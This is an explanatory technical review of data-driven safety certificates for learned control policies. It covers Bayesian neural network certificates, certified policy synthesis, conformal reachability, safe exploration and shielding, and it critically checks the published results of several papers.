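Reusing training samples for certification weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how hard the training problem is. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, measured this on a system with two state variables and 1,000 trajectories from random starting states. All the trajectories were safe and nobody had tuned the system on them, so the simple count limits the share of unsafe trajectories to 1.1 per cent. Rickard and colleagues then trained a neural network as a barrier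 function on the same trajectories. The limit on the probability that this barrier fails on a new trajectory was weaker, at 4.4 per cent on average. Training took about two hours, while the count took a few seconds.

Enlarging the unsafe region so that about 1.3 per cent of trajectories entered it raised the bound for the barrier to 38.7 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the simple count. The barrier's bound was higher because the training algorithm had to set aside many difficult trajectories before it found a barrier for the rest, and each trajectory set aside counts towards the bound.

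Allowing a small share of exceptions greatly reduces the data needed. For an electric motor with two state variables, an earlier method needed 257,149 samples to certify safety from every starting state with 99 per cent confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories to limit the risk to 1 per cent at the same confidence. For a system with four state variables, the earlier method gave no useful confidence even with 10¹⁹ samples, while 1,000 trajectories limited the risk to 2 per cent.

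## Choosing the policy that raises the guaranteed probability

Robust value iteration on an IMDP finds the best policy and certifies it in the same calculation. The BNN certificates of Wicker and colleagues can also be used to search for the policy with the strongest guarantee, instead of certifying whatever policy ordinary training produces.

Ordinary training maximises a reward. In the 2023 puck experiments, an action earned a reward for moving the puck closer to the goal, minus a penalty for being near an obstacle. The penalty is finite, so a policy may gain more by passing close to an obstacle than it loses. Training also follows single simulated trajectories, whereas the certificate takes the lowest value among all the cells the next state might fall in. A path that clears an obstacle by less than the width of a cell can therefore succeed in almost every simulation and still have a certified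 probability of 0.

Suppose the puck is near a corner of the obstacle and can steer either close to the corner or wide of it. Steering close succeeds with probability 0.93. But for weight vectors holding 30 per cent of the posterior probability, the box of possible next states touches the obstacle, and for the rest the lowest certified value is 0.95. Leaving aside the cut-off for noise, the certified probability is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Steering wide succeeds with probability 0.88, because the puck sometimes runs out of time. But every weight vector then leads only to cells with a certified value of at least 0.85, so the certified probability is 0.85.

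Steering wide lowers the actual success probability from 0.93 to 0.88 but raises the guaranteed probability from 0.665 to 0.85. Nobody can compute the actual probabilities for a BNN, so the designer knows only the guaranteed ones. Wicker and colleagues therefore claim only that the policy they find succeeds under the model with probability at least as high as the improved bound, not that it has the highest success probability.

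### The maximally certified policy

Wicker and colleagues call a policy π* *maximally certified* if

L(q, 0) under π* = max over all policies π of L(q, 0) under π, for every cell q

where L(q, k) is the certified value of cell q at step k. One policy has to be best from all starting cells at once, and it isn't obvious that such a policy exists. Their Theorem 2 constructs it with a backward recursion:

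L*(q, N) = 1 for goal cells and 0 for all others

L*(q, k) = max over actions u of ηⁿ · Σ v(j−1) · M(j, u) for safe cells

Goal cells keep the value 1 at every step. M(j, u) is the posterior probability of the weight vectors that fall in band j when the puck takes action u from cell q. The formula differs from the earlier bound only in taking a maximum over actions instead of using the action that a given policy prescribes. It uses the lower end of each band, v(j−1), where the printed theorem uses the upper end.

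Suppose that at step k+1 the values L* are at least as high in every cell as those of any other policy. For any policy π and cell q at step k, replacing π's later actions with the best ones does not lower the value of any next cell, so it cannot lower the bound for q. Replacing π's action in q with the best one cannot lower the bound either. L*(q, k) is therefore at least as high as the value under π. Since this holds in every cell, the same policy is best from all of them.

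The argument requires that the bound for q never falls when the values of the next cells rise. This condition holds if each weight vector is placed in the band containing the lowest value it guarantees. It can fail under the paper's stricter definition, which counts a weight vector only if all its next cells lie in the same band. With levels at 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, a weight vector that leads to two cells with value 0.6 contributes 0.5. If a better policy raises the value of one of those cells to 0.95, the two cells lie in different bands and the contribution drops to zero. Algorithm 1 can behave the same way, because it sets its threshold to the highest value nearby. Wicker and colleagues derive the theorem from a standard result on dynamic programming and do not discuss this condition. Certificates remain valid when the condition fails, but another policy may then have a better certificate.

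### Searching a grid of actions

The maximum over actions is a hard optimisation problem, because the bound can have many local peaks. Algorithm 2 of Wicker and colleagues therefore tries a finite list of actions. For each cell and step, it does the following:

1. Divide the range of actions into small regions and take the midpoint of each.
2. For each of these actions, draw 250 weight vectors from the posterior.
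3. For each weight vector, compute a box that contains every possible next state from the cell, and find the lowest certified value among the cells it touches.
4. Average the 250 values, and keep the action with the highest average.

For the puck, the list contains 100 force vectors. If they form a ten-by-ten grid of midpoints, each force component ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, so the policy never pushes with full force. A coarse list can omit the best action, but the method can still certify whichever action the policy selects.

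The average in step 4 only ranks actions and cannot serve as the certificate. An average of 250 random values between 0 and 1 has a standard error of up to 0.03. If all 100 actions were equally good, the highest average would exceed the true value by up to about 0.08 by chance, and the recursion would carry this error back to earlier steps. The average also omits the factor ηⁿ for noise outside the fixed range. The certificate has to come from computing the valid bound for the chosen actions, and that bound holds for any policy, regardless of how it was found.

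With t options for each of c action components, the search takes on the order of

tᶜ · N · mⁿ

evaluations, where N is the horizon and mⁿ the number of cells. For a grid the size of the puck's policy table and 50 steps, this is about 150 million combinations of cell, step and action, each with 250 networks to bound. Synthesis took 8 hours on the 90 processor cores that needed 6 hours to certify a given policy. The formula suggests a much larger difference for 100 actions, and Wicker and colleagues do not explain why it was so small. A puck that moves in four dimensions would have four force components, so the same spacing would give 10,000 actions per cell instead of 100.

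### Neural network policies

A neural network doesn't need the list of actions and can share what it learns between neighbouring cells. Wicker and colleagues train one network for each time step, working backward from the last. Each network starts with the weights of the following step's network, since the best actions at neighbouring steps are usually similar. In their experiments, the networks have one hidden layer of 36 units, and training uses 15,000 sampled states.

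At step k, the values for step k+1 are already known. They define a well-certified region, where the value is at least some threshold p, and a poorly certified region, where it is at most 1 − p. Training draws several networks from the BNN posterior, averages their predictions of the next state, and minimises

α · (distance to the well-certified region) − (1 − α) · (distance to the poorly certified region)

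With α = 0.25, staying away from bad states counts three times as much as approaching good ones. The printed formula has the opposite signs, which would suit maximising. It also sums the predictions, but only an average makes sense there.

This loss is computed at a single state, but a certificate has to cover a whole cell. A second version therefore uses the largest loss over all states within a distance ε of the sampled one. The method that encloses the network's outputs also gives a differentiable upper bound on this largest loss, which gradient descent can reduce.

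The loss is only a proxy for the certified probability, because the average prediction may lie in a well-certified region even when no single network's prediction does. As with the grid of actions, the final certificate comes from computing the bound separately. Wicker and colleagues report that the neural version strongly improved the one-step bound for a 12-dimensional puck, with ε = 0.025. Their main results use the grid of actions.

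In the more direct 2021 version of the method, Wicker and colleagues added the certified bound to the reward and adjusted the policy's weights by gradient steps to increase both. They note that this may not find the policy with the highest certified bound, though it improved the starting policy considerably. They describe the bound as differentiable, but in the printed algorithm each box of weights either passes or fails, so the bound changes in jumps, and between jumps it gives the gradient steps no direction to follow. The distances in the 2023 loss, by contrast, change smoothly.

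### Certificates before and after

Wicker and colleagues compared learned and synthesised policies on three layouts for the puck. V1 has one obstacle between the start and the goal, V2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaved triangles. The last column below is the average certified probability divided by the coverage, which gives the average over states with a certified probability above 0.

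| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average certified probability | Coverage | Average where certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| V1 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| V2 | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
| V2 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

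The average certified probability rises by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. The paper's introduction claims an eight- to ninefold increase on one benchmark, which the table does not support. The abstract, consistent with the table, reports that on the hardest layout the average more than triples and coverage more than quadruples.

Coverage counts every state with a bound above 0, however weak, so it can rise while the average bound in those states falls. On V1 and V2, coverage grew by less than a third, and most of the gain came from stronger bounds in states that already had one. On Zigzag, the learned policy had strong certificates in fewer than a fifth of the states, many of them probably in or next to the goal. The synthesised policy had certificates almost everywhere, but they were weaker on average because they also covered states far from the goal.

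However, the two V1 averages cannot both come from the printed bound over the same set of states. Under the ceiling of 0.961 for cells outside the goal, the synthesised policy could average 0.789 only if at least 30 per cent of all states lay in the goal. Goal cells have the value 1 under every policy, so the learned policy would then average at least 0.30, not 0.212.

The likely cause is that the synthesised averages are Algorithm 2's scores, which leave out the noise factor. Restoring that factor would lower the value by a third for a state ten steps from the goal. If all the certified states were that far away, the average for V1 would be about 0.53, still 2.5 times the average for the learned policy. The improvement therefore seems real, even if its published size is doubtful.

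The next table adds the synthesised policies to the comparison near the goal that Wicker and colleagues made in 2021.

| System | Simulated, learned | Simulated, synthesised | Certified, learned | Certified, synthesised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.738 | 0.986 | 0.444 | 0.960 |
| Car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.971 |

The hovercraft's 0.971 is also above the 0.951 ceiling for five state variables, unless a good share of the runs started inside the goal.

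### Safer, or easier to verify?

A policy's certified probability can rise because the policy fails less often or because the analysis gives a tighter bound. The 2021 figures help separate these causes, since the certified probability equals the success probability minus the looseness of the bound.

The hovercraft succeeded in all 100 runs before synthesis, so with 95 per cent confidence its failure probability was already below 3 per cent. Its certified probability rose by 0.30, and at most about a tenth of this gain can come from fewer failures. The rest must come from a tighter analysis. The car's smaller gain of 0.07 could come partly from either.

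The puck's certified probability rose by 0.52. Simulated success rose by 0.25, and the gap between simulation and certificate narrowed by the remaining 0.27. Wicker and colleagues traced part of the improvement to the synthesised actions correcting a fault in the original controller, which in some states did not push hard enough in one direction.

On the 2023 layouts, simulated success rose by 0.14 to 0.19 and the average certified probability by 0.41 to 0.58. These averages cover different starting states, so subtracting one increase from the other would be inexact, but the pattern again suggests that both effects contributed. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the specification, under which hitting an obstacle is a failure regardless of progress. In the synthesised policies, actions near obstacles and the table's edge point away from them more consistently. The exceptions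 are mostly states where the choice of action hardly matters, such as those that are already unsafe or have two equally good directions.

A policy becomes easier to verify if it keeps the whole box of possible next states inside cells with high values. It may do this by leaving more room around corners or choosing actions for which the plausible models make similar predictions. These changes need not affect how often the policy succeeds.

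Shen and Chou trained networks to be easier to verify, for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They added a penalty to the usual loss for the total width of the certified sets of reachable states, and gradually lengthened the horizon during training. On 1,000 random starting regions, these networks had much tighter reachable sets than ordinarily trained ones but performed slightly worse.

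Shen and Chou applied the same penalty to the dynamics models, which is riskier. A designer can choose a policy because it is easy to analyse, but a dynamics model has to describe the real system. The penalty favours models in which nearby states drift apart slowly, even if the real system behaves differently. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and suggest adding measured bounds on the model's error.

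### Optimising against a flawed model

Does the danger that a search exploits errors in the learned model also apply to a search for the highest certificate?

The bound is valid for every policy at once, so under the model, the chosen policy succeeds at least as often as its certified probability, however many policies were searched. This is not true of ordinary simulated scores, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

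The protection fails where the model is wrong. Suppose the puck can pass the obstacle on either side. On the left, data are plentiful, the certified probability is 0.85 and the real success probability is 0.9. On the right, the posterior is far too confident about the friction, so the certified probability is 0.95 although the real success probability is 0.6. Maximising the certified probability selects the right side because the model is overconfident there, whereas a policy chosen without the model might have gone either way.

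Accurate epistemic uncertainty counteracts this. Where data are scarce, plausible weight vectors predict different next states, and some of these states fall in cells with low values, which lowers the certified probability. Searching does no harm in the ideal case where the true dynamics are a draw from the prior and the posterior is exact. Given the data, the expected success probability of any policy is then its posterior average, even if the policy was chosen using the data, because the choice contains no further information about the dynamics.

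BNN certificates fall short of this ideal because they redraw the weights at every step. In the earlier example of a puck gliding towards an obstacle 4 units away, redrawing made a likely collision look almost impossible, so a search for the highest certificate would not favour a policy that brakes.

The certified probability also depends on how the posterior is approximated. When Wicker and colleagues repeated the V1 experiment with variational inference, epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times lower than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The learned policy's average certified probability rose from 0.212 to 0.399, which they attribute to the lower uncertainty, while its simulated success rose only from 0.789 to 0.832. After synthesis, the average certified probabilities were close, at 0.762 and 0.789. In the appendix to their 2021 paper, they acknowledge that the certified probabilities may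 not match the real ones if the posterior is flawed.

An inaccurate model can produce a weaker certificate rather than a falsely strong one. When Wicker and colleagues stopped variational training after 10 or 50 passes through the data, the model's predictions over ten steps were clearly wrong, and the certificates were weaker than after 250 or 1,500 passes.

The published success rates are only limited evidence about whether the synthesised policies exploited model errors. A success rate of 0.94 or 1.00 would suggest that they did not if the trajectories were simulated with the puck's true equations. But Wicker and colleagues describe the simulated trajectories in one place as runs of the BNN and in another as runs in the real environment, and they do not specify in the table of results which kind they used.

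### Guarantees that survive the search

A confidence guarantee can extend the protection from the model to the real system if it covers all policies simultaneously. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that does this for systems with unknown dynamics and noise. Like the method of Nazeri and colleagues, the tool builds an IMDP from sampled transitions and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The transitions come from a simulator that can start from any state.

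With confidence 1 − β, all the transition intervals are correct at once. When they are, the lower bound is valid for every policy on the grid, so the designer can choose a policy after seeing the data. This requires wider intervals, because each one has to hold with much higher confidence than 1 − β.

Badings and colleagues reduce this drawback by sampling in two batches. They use a small first batch to find which next cells are likely for each cell and action, and a second, independent batch to compute the intervals for those cells only. The tool counts the probability of landing anywhere else as failure. The intervals remain valid because the second batch is not used to choose the cells.

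An optional second layer also bounds the probability of reaching a block of neighbouring cells. If a box of possible next states straddles two cells, the next state is not guaranteed to fall in either one, but the box may lie entirely inside their block. The extra bounds rule out some of the worst cases, so they can raise the certified probability.

More data also help raise the guaranteed probability. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) tested a similar approach on a car, a pendulum and an oscillator. It reports that with only 1,000 samples, the intervals were much wider and the resulting policies had lower guaranteed probabilities.

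These guarantees still depend on the simulator and the Lipschitz bound. If the simulator has the wrong friction, the intervals will be correct for the simulated system but may not hold for the real one.

### Training the policy and its error bounds together

One can also train a policy and its certificate at the same time. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, contrasts this with finding a certificate first and then working out the actions. Žikelić and colleagues trained the two together for known dynamics. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, extend the idea to unknown dynamics by jointly training a policy, a dynamics model, and a network that predicts the size of the model's error.

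The policy's loss combines the reward with a penalty for the worst safety violation among all states within the predicted error of the model's trajectory. The penalty covers only a few steps at first. This horizon grows by one step whenever the policy appears safe, and otherwise after a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the method collects new trajectories with the current policy and retrains the dynamics model on them. If the policy moves into a region where the model is wrong, the next round collects data there, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors.

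As with Algorithm 2, the quantities used in training do not count as proof. After training, Ma and colleagues run the finished policy 1,000 more times and measure how far the actual states are from the model's predictions. They use 100 of these runs to decide how to weight errors at different steps. For each of the other 900, they record the largest weighted error, and they set the error margin from the 811th smallest of these values. A new run stays within the margin at every step with probability at least 0.9. This technique, *conformal prediction*, requires no prior and no assumption about the form of the dynamics, only that the new run comes from the same distribution as the measured ones.

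They then check 2,000 new starting states. A state passes if the predicted trajectory, widened by the error margin, contains no unsafe state. The certified probability of safety is

( share that pass − √( ln(2/δ) / 2s ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where s is the number of starting states, α = 0.1 is the probability of leaving the margin, and δ = 0.05 covers the random choice of starting states. Even if all 2,000 pass, the result is only 0.83.

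Multiplying by 1 − α assumes that the margin holds with probability 0.9 from each starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states, and the misses could fall mostly on the states that pass. Subtracting 0.1 instead would avoid the assumption. The result changes little when nearly all states pass, but a pass rate of 0.5 would give 0.40 instead of 0.45, before the other corrections.

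Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others that train policies for reward under safety constraints, on tasks with up to 72 dimensions. In balancing a pole on a cart, none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs certified safety with high probability for at least 50. Some of the other policies earned more reward on some tasks, but their safety was very poor in each case.

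For the quadrotor, two of the other methods had strong certificates over long horizons, but their drones had learned to stay almost in place and earned close to the minimum reward. Under a reach-avoid specification, a policy that stays in place outside the goal would have a certified probability of 0.

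## Keeping a system safe while it is still learning

The certified probability may be zero in the far corner of the table simply because the training data contain no transitions from there. Collecting those data means sending the puck into the corner, and nobody can certify that run. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) describes this circular problem, in which an accurate model requires data, but which data can be collected safely depends on the dynamics being learned. The problem matters mainly on real hardware, since a crash in a simulator does no damage.

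Methods that break the circle generally start from a small region where prior knowledge alone shows some simple policy to be safe. They then repeat a loop:

1. Use the current model to certify a policy on some region.
2. Within that region, find the state and action where the model is most uncertain, among those that provably keep the system in the region.
3. Try that action, record the next state and refit the model.
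4. Certify again. The model is now less uncertain, so the region can usually grow.

### A region that grows with the data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gave an early version of this loop for systems without random pushes. A state counts as safe if the policy brings the system back to a target from it, such as an upright position for a pendulum. The proof uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the target, then any run that starts in this region stays in it and converges to the target.

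The true next state is unknown, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use the GP error bound to check the worst case:

v(μ(x, u)) + L·β·s(x, u) < v(x) − margin

Here μ and s are the GP's mean and standard deviation for the next state, β is the factor from the error bound, and L is the Lipschitz constant of v. They check this condition on a grid, and the margin extends the result to the states in between.

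Take a system with one state variable and v(x) = |x|, and ignore the margin. From x = 0.8, the GP predicts a next state of 0.6 with an error of at most 0.15. The next state is at most 0.75, so the condition holds. From x = 1.2, the GP predicts 0.9 with an error of up to 0.4. The next state could be 1.3, so the condition fails. If more data reduce this error to 0.2, the next state is at most 1.1 and the condition holds.

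Exploratory actions only have to keep the system inside the region. If the region extends to 0.8, the learner may push the system away from the target, from 0.5 to a predicted 0.6 ± 0.15, because the certified policy can bring it back afterwards.

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region certified during learning is valid and no exploratory action takes the system out of the certified region. It also ensures that exploration does not stop too early. After finitely many measurements, the learner can safely explore at least as much as a learner that knew the next value of v to within a small tolerance throughout the safe set. These guarantees assume a known bound on the norm of the unknown part of the dynamics, a suitable function v and an initial safe policy.

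Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to keep it from falling once it tilts beyond a certain angle. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, they set β to 2 because the theoretical value made learning too slow. With that value, the error bound no longer holds at all states at once, so the theorem does not cover the experiment.

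Later methods allow random disturbances and dispense with the Lyapunov function and the grid over states. They still need something safe to start from.

### Expanding a set of safe policies

Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider policies with a few adjustable parameters θ, such as the directions in which a vehicle accelerates. Their method learns how the distribution of the state at time t depends on θ and t. They use this distribution to estimate the probability that the state is in the safe region at time t (the safety probability) and the probability that the run ends somewhere from which the system can return to its starting conditions (the reset probability). Resets matter because the method runs each policy many times to measure the effect of the noise.

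The method needs no initial model of the dynamics, but it needs at least one policy and run length that meet the safety and reset requirements. The state distribution must also vary smoothly with θ and t, and the user must supply limits on the norms of the safety and reset functions.

In each iteration, the method runs the chosen policy, estimates its two probabilities from the observed states and updates a kernel regression over all policies. The regression also gives an uncertainty s(θ, t). A new policy qualifies if

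estimated safety probability − β·s(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε

at every time up to the end of the run, and if its reset probability meets a similar condition at the end. Of the policies that qualify, the method runs the one with the greatest uncertainty. It stops when this uncertainty falls below a chosen level η.

They prove that, with high confidence, every policy the method runs and every policy in the final set meets both thresholds. Within that set, the estimation errors are at most proportional to η. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the number of iterations grows at most like 1/η³, and it is enough for the number of runs per policy to grow like the cube of the number of iterations. By these bounds, halving η could take 8 times as many iterations and 512 times as many runs of each policy.

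The safety probability applies to each moment separately, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a reach-avoid specification. Suppose each run has ten time steps, and at each step a different tenth of the runs is outside the safe region. The safety probability is then 0.9 at every step, although every run is outside the region at one step.

The experiment used a simulated vehicle in a square area with strong gusts around one point. After 1,000 iterations, Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predicted safety probabilities with simulated ones for 1,000 random policies:

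| Required safety and reset probability | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| none | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability. It probably arises because kernel regression predicts values near zero far from the data, so the model treats most unexplored policies as unsafe. Such errors do not endanger the system, but they show how poorly the model predicts safety outside its certified set. Strict thresholds can also end exploration early. The method expands step by step from the initial policy, so it may never reach safe policies that are separated from it by unsafe ones.

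### A backup policy that can take over

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, lets a neural network policy learn freely but checks each action before the system carries it out. The check, called a *shield*, relies on a simple backup policy and an invariant set, a region in which the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. For each proposed action, the shield does the following:

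1. Predict the next state with a GP.
2. Predict up to N further steps under the backup policy, carrying the uncertainty forward by moment matching, as in PILCO. This gives an ellipsoid of likely states for each step.
3. Allow the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, use the backup policy's action.

A puck may therefore head for the obstacle at speed 0.5 as long as it has room to brake, plus a margin for uncertainty. When the shield rejects an action, the system can still recover because the previous action passed the same check.

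If each check has at most a 0.0001 probability of being wrong, the total probability of failure is at most 0.02 over 200 steps and 0.1 over 1,000. Goodall reports matching lower bounds on the probability of staying safe, 0.98 for balancing a pole and 0.90 for driving a car out of a valley. Checking recovery by simulation instead would take about 46,000 samples per action at 99 per cent confidence. Moment matching needs much less computation, but looking 20 steps ahead still took 1.65 seconds for the pole, which is too slow to balance a real one.

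These bounds depend on the ellipsoids being large enough. Goodall takes their radius, 3.82 standard deviations, from the normal distribution of a single variable. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that radius contains a Gaussian state with probability 0.994, not 0.9999. The probability of crossing one flat boundary is below 0.0001, but a full proof has to cover every boundary and every step of the recovery. With four boundaries and 20 steps, the risk per check could be as high as 0.005, and the bound over 200 steps would then guarantee nothing.

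Moment matching also probably underestimates the uncertainty over several steps, and it assumes that the predicted states are roughly Gaussian. Goodall tested this assumption with 5,000 samples per step. The samples passed for most steps in the pole task, but in the obstacle tasks they failed the test for skewness at nearly all later steps.

The shield worked well once the GP had enough data. At the end of training, its measured safety probability was 1 on all ten simulated tasks, while two standard methods that limit only the expected number of violations were unsafe on most of them. On some tasks, the shield reduced the reward. In a version of the pole task with a different reward, the shielded policy got a reward of 31, compared with 65 for a shield that knew the exact dynamics and 152 for an unshielded method with a safety probability of 0.98.

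The shielded system violated the safety constraints early in training because the Gaussian process was not yet well calibrated. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, so it does not apply to this period, when the model has the least data.

The method also requires a backup policy and its invariant set in advance, which Goodall names as a limitation. In the experiments, both came from the simulators' dynamics, which the learner was assumed not to know. The results depend heavily on them. For a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for survival, but it never used anything it had learned. Goodall adds that GP calculations can become too demanding above about 20 state variables.

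### Constraints on a set of sampled models

The method of Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, needs no backup policy during a run. It relies on the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues that a large enough set of functions drawn from a GP probably contains one close to the true dynamics. The method draws M functions at the start. After each episode, it clips them to the GP's updated error bounds, then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

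expected cost under model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

where d is the cost allowed per episode and Δ is a margin for the distance between the true dynamics and the closest sample.

To make the policy explore, the algorithm also requires the model's total uncertainty along the predicted run to reach a chosen minimum. A policy that already visits enough uncertain places can maximise reward without exploring further. If no safe policy reaches the minimum, little remains to be learned about the safe policies, so the algorithm drops the requirement and returns the best safe policy.

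Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode and learning ends after finitely many episodes. They assume that at least one policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start. The guarantee bounds the average cost over runs, so the cost of an individual run can exceed d. If a failure has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, setting d = 0.1 limits the probability of failure to 0.1 per episode.

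The theorem requires far more samples than anyone could draw. If the closest sample is within ζ of the truth in each of n state variables, the margin is

Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C / σ

where T is the number of steps, C the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, Δ is 200,000·ζ. For a cost limit of 10, ζ therefore has to be below 0.00005. If the GP's prior variance is 1, a sampled function comes that close to its mean at even a single input with a probability of only 0.00004. For δ = 0.1 and a norm limit of 1, the formula then requires more than 10¹⁸ samples.

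The GP experiments used 30 samples. Vignola and colleagues describe the theoretical number as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They tested the method five times each on swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Costs stayed within the limit in every episode, and the final rewards were close to optimal. When they applied the constraint only to the GP's mean prediction, the costs exceeded the limit on both tasks, so even 30 samples improved safety.

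The main experiments also departed from the theory by drawing the unknown part of the dynamics afresh at every step. As in the corridor example, this can hide errors that persist throughout a run. In a separate comparison, using 30 fixed functions instead gave similar rewards and, again, no violations.

Vignola and colleagues also tested a version with five neural networks on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. They measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that allowed light contact. They first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions collected with a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on that policy and stayed within the limit. It lost more energy in collisions when it used only the average prediction of the five networks. The GP theorems do not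 apply to this version, so the experiment is the only evidence that it is safe.

### How failure probabilities add up

A certificate for one policy and one data set gives little assurance during learning, because both change after every update. Each refit of the puck's BNN, for instance, requires a new certificate. At about 6 hours per certificate, 50 updates would take more than 12 days of computing.

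The confidence levels also add up. If each of 20 updates brings a certificate with 95 per cent confidence, the combined risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 1. One remedy is to give later updates a smaller share of the total risk δ:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²(n + 1)²), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

These shares add up to δ however long learning continues. With δ = 0.05, the first update may be wrong with probability 0.03, the tenth with 0.0003 and the hundredth with 0.000003. The error margins widen only moderately, because they typically grow with √(2 ln(1/δₙ)). At the hundredth update, this factor is about twice its value for a single certificate with δ = 0.05. Vignola and colleagues propose this schedule for a variant that draws new functions after every episode.

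The alternative is an error bound that holds for all amounts of data at once, so that δ counts only once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use such a bound in their theorem. They also intersect each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so a state-action pair that passes the safety check never fails it later.

Even if every certificate is valid, a run can still fail because of noise. If run i has a certified success probability of pᵢ, then

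Pr(at least one failure during learning) ≤ δ + Σ (1 − pᵢ)

With δ = 0.05 and 50 runs each certified at 0.999, the bound on the probability of any failure during learning is 0.10. At 0.99 per run it is 0.55, and at 0.9 it reaches 1 after ten runs. A certification level that is acceptable for a single run of a finished policy may therefore be far too low for learning, which takes many runs. For the pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the per-run failure probabilities sum to zero because the motion has no noise.

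The other guarantees add up in the same way. If the method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues runs 1,000 policies once each with ε = 0.1, up to 100 runs on average may be outside the safe region at a given moment. The race car's expected cost limit of 15 per episode allows a total of 1,125 over 75 episodes.

Goodall's bound of 0.98 covers one episode of 200 steps, and after 50 episodes the failure probabilities add up to 1. Goodall suggests lowering the risk allowed per step over time, much like the schedule above, which would extend the guarantee to any number of steps. With a total risk of 0.1, the check at step 100,000 could then have an error probability of at most about 10⁻¹². For a single variable, the margin would grow from 3.7 to 7 standard deviations. The wider margin takes no extra computation, but a Gaussian approximation is unlikely to be accurate that far from the mean.

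## How far the guarantee carries over to the real system

Wicker and colleagues state that their results are valid for a specific BNN posterior. A certified probability of 0.9 is a fact about that model, and it holds for a real puck only under further conditions:

- The posterior, or the set of plausible models, covers the true dynamics. If the real friction is 0.5 but every plausible model has friction above 0.9, the proof does not cover the real table.
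- The noise has the assumed form. If the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the range that Wicker and colleagues allow for covers only 80 per cent of the noise in each variable instead of 99. For all four variables together, it then covers 41 per cent instead of 96.
- The controller knows the state. If the camera is off by 0.1 units, the policy chooses its actions for the wrong place.
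- Conditions stay the same. If someone polishes the table after the data collection, the friction changes and the model is out of date.

BNN certificates also redraw the weights at every step, whereas the friction of a real table stays fixed.

### One task, two posteriors

On the V1 layout, epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times lower with variational inference than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

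| Inference method | Policy | Simulated success | Average certified probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| Variational inference | Learned | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Variational inference | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 |

The learned policy's certified probability almost doubles when the uncertainty is lower. Wicker and colleagues measure the uncertainty as a variance, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2.

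An overconfident model can produce a higher certificate. Suppose a policy steers a puck past an obstacle with a predicted clearance of 0.1 units, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1. Under this model, the puck clears the obstacle with probability 0.84. A second model with a ninth of the variance would raise this probability to 0.999 for the same puck and policy. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the second model understates the risk of a collision by a factor of more than 100.

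The comparison is complicated because each policy learned from its own BNN, so the two policies probably differ as well. According to the appendix, the variational posterior came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training and uses no prior over the weights. The Monte Carlo posterior may also be too narrow. It consists of 500 samples from a single chain, after discarding only the first 25, and such a short chain can miss part of the posterior.

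The two averages are close after synthesis, probably because the search tends to choose actions for which the plausible models make similar predictions, so their differences elsewhere matter less.

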